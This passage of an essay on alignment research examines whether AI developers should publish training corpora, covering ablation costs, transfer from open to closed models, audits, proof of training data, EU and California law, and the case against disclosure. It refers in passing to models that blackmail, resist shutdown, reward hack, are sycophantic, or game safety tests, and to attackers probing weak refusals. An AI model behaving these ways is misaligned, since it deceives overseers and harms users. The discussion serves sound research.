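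| A 1-billion-parameter model on 32 billion tokens | 233 | $470 |
| A 100-million-parameter model on 3.2 billion tokens | 1.7 | $3 |

Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 GPU-hours. Outsiders who rerun a published recipe don't have to repeat the experiments and failed runs that led to it. Morrison and colleagues found that these took up 82% of the GPU-hours for training Olmo 3.

Ablations of preference data are practical because researchers can continue training from a late checkpoint, which can reduce the cost from millions of dollars to thousands. But a model may have learned a habit before the checkpoint. Removing examples of the habit from later data may then change nothing, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that such examples don't matter.

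Small models are even cheaper, and researchers can fit several experiments into one training run, as Bordt and Pawelczyk did with ten. But small models may learn different things than large ones from the same text. In Grosse and colleagues' shutdown example, the passages that most influenced an 810-million-parameter model merely shared words with the conversation, such as "continue" and "existing". A $3 model can help researchers study how grammar is learned, but they can't learn much about blackmail from it.

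### Why one retrained model is not enough

The random seed determines a model's starting weights and, usually, the order of its data, so two runs on identical data can produce models that behave differently. If researchers remove some documents, retrain once and see a change, they can't be sure whether the documents or the seed caused it.

Influence scores have the same problem. In one case from *f-INE* (2025), a training example had a high score when it came early in the run and a much lower one when it came late. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that we should treat a dataset as producing a range of possible models, and a document's effect as a change in that range. In their simple demonstration, removing one data point had little effect on the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run. The change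 in variation could matter more for safety, because a document might leave a model's average behaviour unchanged and still make the occasional run turn out badly.

Suppose a test score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, and removing some documents lowers it by 2 points on average. The difference between one original run and one altered run has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a 2-point drop could easily be luck. With five runs of each, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to about 0.6 points, and a 2-point drop would be fairly convincing. A well-funded academic group could afford ten runs of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model's post-training, at about $83,000 in total, but ten runs of the 32-billion-parameter model from the beginning of pretraining would cost over $22 million.

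## Applying results from open models to closed ones, and alternatives to publication

Most people use language models whose training data is private, so experiments on Olmo 3 matter to them only if the results also hold for models such as Claude or GPT-6. The argument for publishing training corpora has four premises:

1. Many claims in alignment research are about training data.
2. Outsiders cannot test most of these claims on closed models.
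3. They can test them on fully open models.
4. The results carry over to the models people use.

The catalogue of 14 hypotheses supports the first premise. The second premise holds for most questions about where a behaviour came from, with exceptions such as claims about tests written after a model's release. The studies of Olmo 3, OLMo 2 and Apertus support the third, to the extent that researchers can afford the retraining.

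The fourth premise is the weakest, and it is in tension with the conclusion, because the better open models stand in for closed ones, the weaker the case for making closed developers publish. If results always carried over, a few fully open models would be enough, and Anthropic and OpenAI would not need to publish anything. Only the leading companies' own training data would help if results never carried over.

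### Shared web pages and similar training

Developers train their models on much of the same web data. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin assessed the training data summaries that EU law requires. According to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), most providers named Common Crawl, which supplied about three quarters of Olmo 3's pretraining data.

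Open corpora only partly overlap with Claude's training data. Besides public web pages, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors, data from Claude users who have opted in, and data that Anthropic generated itself. Open corpora have substitutes for some of this, but not the same text.

Overlap between training corpora helps more when the text being studied is common. Every large web corpus contains stories about dangerous AI, so an experiment on their effects at least concerns text that Claude almost certainly trained on too. A particular set of preference pairs, or an article about one safety test, may be in one corpus but not another.

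Open and closed models also go through similar training stages, and open models learn directly from closed ones. For example, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini generated some of Olmo 3's midtraining data. This can make a resemblance misleading. If Olmo 3 and a closed model share a habit, similar data may have caused it in both, or Olmo 3 may have learned it from closed models' outputs.

### Differences in scale, post-training and lineage

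Experiments on small models can overstate or understate effects in larger ones. Documents about AI behaviour affected OpenAI's larger model much less than they had affected Tice and colleagues' small models, so small models may exaggerate the effect of such text. But larger models memorize text after seeing fewer copies of it, so a small model may understate the effect of a test leaking into the training data.

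Post-training is harder to match because companies guard it closely. Differences in post-training may be one reason Olmo 3 became broadly misaligned less consistently than Anthropic's models did after learning to reward hack.

Open models also differ from each other. Different model families began yielding to pressure at different stages of training, and training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21 points but produced little improvement in Llama or OLMo 2. If a result from Olmo 3 doesn't hold in Apertus, it is weak evidence about Claude.

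Suppose three open models, treated as a random sample of language models, all show an effect. This result can't rule out, at the usual 95% level, that most models lack the effect. If 63% of all models lacked it, three randomly chosen models would all show it about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). If 30 out of 30 models showed it, the same calculation would put the upper limit on the share lacking it at about 10%.

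Real samples contain no closed models. Many of the open models in them also share a base model or a dataset, so 30 lineages provide less evidence than 30 independent cases would. Repeating an experiment on models from unrelated developers is therefore more useful than repeating it on several versions of Olmo.

### What one open model can prove

Whether a result transfers from open models to closed ones matters less for some claims. The claim that preference training is always the source of sycophancy would be disproved by a single model that was sycophantic before that stage, and Yang and colleagues found three. Their result doesn't have to carry over to Claude, because a claim about all models also covers Olmo 3.

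| Claim | What a result from one open model can do |
|---|---|
| Preference training is always the source of sycophancy | Refute it |
| Preference pairs can weaken refusals | Prove it |
| Sycophancy usually starts before post-training | Add one case to the count |
| Science fiction taught Claude to blackmail | Make it more or less plausible |

Someone who believes the claim in the first row can weaken it by adding "usually" or "in the largest models". But outsiders can't test the weaker claim if it covers only models whose training they can't examine.

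An ablation on Olmo 3 could show that stories about dangerous AI can cause a model to blackmail people, but not that they caused Claude to do so.

### Five alternatives to publication

Developers could make some claims about closed models testable without releasing the corpus.

| Arrangement | Claims it makes testable | Whom the reader must trust |
|---|---|---|
| The developer reports train-test overlap | Whether copies of published test items are in the corpus | The developer |
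| An auditor or government institute gets private access | Membership, absence and frequency claims, plus counterfactual claims if it can retrain | The auditor, and the developer to hand over the whole corpus |
| The developer offers a public search tool | Membership, absence and frequency claims about exact wording | The developer to index everything |
| The developer runs and publishes ablations | Counterfactual and origin claims about its own model | The developer |
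| The developer gives cryptographic proof of the training data | None alone, but it confirms which corpus the model trained on | Whoever checks the proof |

### Reports of train-test overlap

Train-test overlap is the extent to which test data appears in the training data. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) compare a report of this overlap to the confidence interval that statisticians publish with a result. They cite GPT-4 as a cautionary example. OpenAI had reported a strong score on Codeforces problems and no contamination, but an outside check found that the model solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones.

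They then examined one flagship model from each of 30 developers, counting only results published before September 2024. Nine models passed, four because their developers had released the training data and five, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, because their developers had published a method and statistics.

Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies they studied adequately reported overlap in 2025. Four of these companies, OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer, had passed in the earlier study by Zhang, Klyman and colleagues. The change may be due to stricter marking as well as greater secrecy, because the earlier study set a minimum threshold and did not judge the quality of each method. The 13 companies also don't include the nonprofits that release their data.

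Zhang, Klyman and colleagues also give credit to developers who report filtering out test items before training, which is how Apple passed. A developer can report this honestly and still be wrong, as Ai2 was about ZebraLogic.

### Private access and search tools

An auditor with access to a company's training corpus could repeat everything Spiesberger and colleagues did with Olmo 3, including the search for semantic duplicates. People without that access couldn't check the auditor's work, but a second auditor with different interests could.

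The EU's AI Office is the most obvious candidate. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission's first demands under these powers covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. None of them asked where a behaviour came from, though the same powers might later cover such questions.

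Government researchers don't always have access to training data. The UK AI Security Institute had to use public models when it tried to reproduce Anthropic's result on reward hacking.

A closed developer could let everyone run their own searches of its training data with a tool like OLMoTrace that returns only the number of matches, which would reveal very little text. The tool would miss semantic duplicates unless it also searched by meaning.

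Outsiders could partly check whether such a tool was complete. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can finish more than half of the MATH-500 problems from their opening words, so a search of its corpus that found no copies of them would be suspicious. Publishers who had hidden random numbers in their articles could search for those numbers. These checks would expose a carelessly built index, but they probably wouldn't catch a developer who removed a few embarrassing documents.

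### Ablations by the developer

Ablations by a closed model's developer would be more useful than a published corpus for testing claims about why the model does something. Few outsiders could afford to retrain a leading company's model even if they had all the data, while the developer already has the data, hardware and checkpoints.

The developer also chooses which experiments to run and which to publish. A company that ran ten ablations and reported only the two that made it look good could mislead people without stating anything false. It could reduce this problem by announcing each experiment and its predicted result in advance, and by letting an outside group choose which documents to remove.

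### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in 2023 that developers could prove what a model trained on, and called this proof of training data. In outline, such a scheme could work like this:

1. During training, the developer saves regular checkpoints and computes a hash of the data used between each one and the next. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash.
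2. The developer publishes the hashes, which commit it to the data without revealing the text.
3. Later, a verifier picks some of these stretches of training at random, receives the data for them and checks it against the hashes.
4. The verifier repeats the training for those stretches and checks that it arrives at very nearly the same weights.

Random checks are good at catching large deceptions but not small ones. Suppose training has 10,000 stretches and the developer has lied about 1% of them. A verifier who repeats 100 stretches has a 63% chance of finding at least one lie (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the developer has lied about only one stretch, the chance is 1%, and that stretch could easily contain a 500-question test. Different chips also give slightly different results, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences in the weights, which could hide the effect of a few extra documents.

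The scheme would be most useful alongside an audit or a search tool, where it would reduce the need to trust the developer to hand over the right corpus. It would not show how any document affected the model.

### What the EU and California require

Two laws now require developers to describe their training data. Neither requires them to release anything a researcher could search for a particular sentence, so the laws make almost none of the hypotheses in the catalogue testable.

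The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage from pretraining to alignment. For a text model, it asks for:

- the amount of text, in one of three bands (under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more)
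- the latest month in which the developer collected data
- the names of large public datasets
- the top 10% of crawled domain names, by amount of content
- whether the developer trained on users' conversations with the model
- which AI models on the market generated synthetic training data

The template does not require the exact mix of sources or a list of specific works. Its size bands would put Olmo 3, with 5.9 trillion tokens, alongside a model trained on a thousandth as much. A public dataset counts as large only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. For a model trained on 5.9 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be about 177 billion tokens. A public dataset as big as Olmo 3's midtraining mix could therefore go unnamed, even though Olmo 3's tendency to yield to users rose sharply when it began training on that mix.

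The date is the most useful item for testing hypotheses, because it can rule out training on safety tests released after it. The names of the models that generated synthetic data could help trace a habit such as flattery back one step, to one of those models. A list of domains could show that a corpus drew on a forum about AI risk, but not which posts it included.

Developers have not even provided all of this. In August 2026, AIAL found that no provider had named the specific sites it crawled. Anthropic's (2026) summary for Claude Opus 5 lists categories such as technical documentation and maths sites, and top-level domains such as .com and .org. Its crawling ran until July 2026, so readers can't use the date to rule out anything published before then.

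By early December, the tracker in AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. It grades the summaries using a method from Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's summary got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while the original Apertus summary got an A and an A+.

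The AI Office can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to publish a proper summary. But the European Commission says that when the Office enforces this duty, it will not check whether a model was trained on specific content. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a "high-level summary" with 12 items, including the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points "in general ranges", the collection period, and whether the developer used synthetic data (AGORA, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, 2024). The law exempts some security, aviation and defence systems.

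The law is especially unhelpful for questions about contamination because it defines training to include testing, so a developer could list a benchmark that it used only for testing. A reader who found MATH-500 in the summary would not know whether the model had trained on it.

According to Crowell's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, AB 2013 sets no penalties, and it is unclear whether a phrase such as "trained on a large corpus of internet text and images" would satisfy it. xAI is trying to overturn the law. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it, saying that the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular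 AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

Both laws require roughly a list of sources, which Blankvoort considers useful mainly for assessing rights. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that such mandates won't make companies accountable as long as the practices and reasoning behind their systems stay hidden. For alignment research, the choice of filters is a good example of these hidden practices and reasoning.

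### The case against publication

**Competition** is xAI's main argument against California's training data law. The company calls its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025) and says that developers spend a lot of time and money finding good data (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing*, 2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, replies that large companies control what the public can learn about their systems, and that disclosure laws can break this monopoly (brief summarized in Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

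xAI's argument is weak against a high-level summary but much stronger against releasing a whole corpus. Olmo 3's synthetic data was expensive to make, and a rival can now download it for nothing. Publishing a corpus a year or two late would protect much of its commercial value. Researchers could still use it to study where behaviours come from, though by then most users would have moved on to newer models.

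Copyright gives companies a more immediate reason not to publish their training data. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion, and a published corpus would show other plaintiffs what to sue over. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) say in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that developers became more secretive partly to avoid liability. Avoiding liability is a poor reason for the public to accept secrecy, but publishing a corpus would also redistribute other people's books and articles, which is a better reason. Developers could avoid some of this by releasing web addresses, hashes and filtering code, so that researchers could rebuild the corpus from public archives.

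**Privacy** is a reason both for and against publishing training data. The European Commission expects disclosure to help people enforce their data protection rights. But a public corpus would reveal a patient's record itself, while membership inference might reveal that the record was in the data. Users who let Anthropic train on their conversations did not agree to have them published. For such data, giving an auditor private access is clearly better than publication.

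**Hazardous content** led the nonprofit LAION to withdraw LAION-5B, a public index of billions of images, in December 2023, after the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to child sexual abuse material in it. The researchers could find the links because the index was public, so keeping it private would have hidden the problem without solving it. A developer could withhold material like this, or instructions for making weapons, and publish the rest. Most of the hypotheses in the catalogue don't depend on the withheld material.

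**Learning and gaming** are the risks most specific to alignment research. Turner's worry about text on misaligned AI also applies to published safety data, because later models may train on it. They could learn the bad behaviour in the examples, or learn to pass the tests without being equally safe elsewhere, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attackers could also use the data, for example by running Bhalla and colleagues' analysis on the preference pairs to find where a model's refusals are weak.

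Developers can mark sensitive files with a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that other developers can use to identify the file and leave it out of training. But Zhang, Klyman and colleagues point out that people use these strings inconsistently and that copies of the same tasks circulate without them. The case for keeping part of a corpus private is therefore strongest for safety tests, at least while developers still rely on them.
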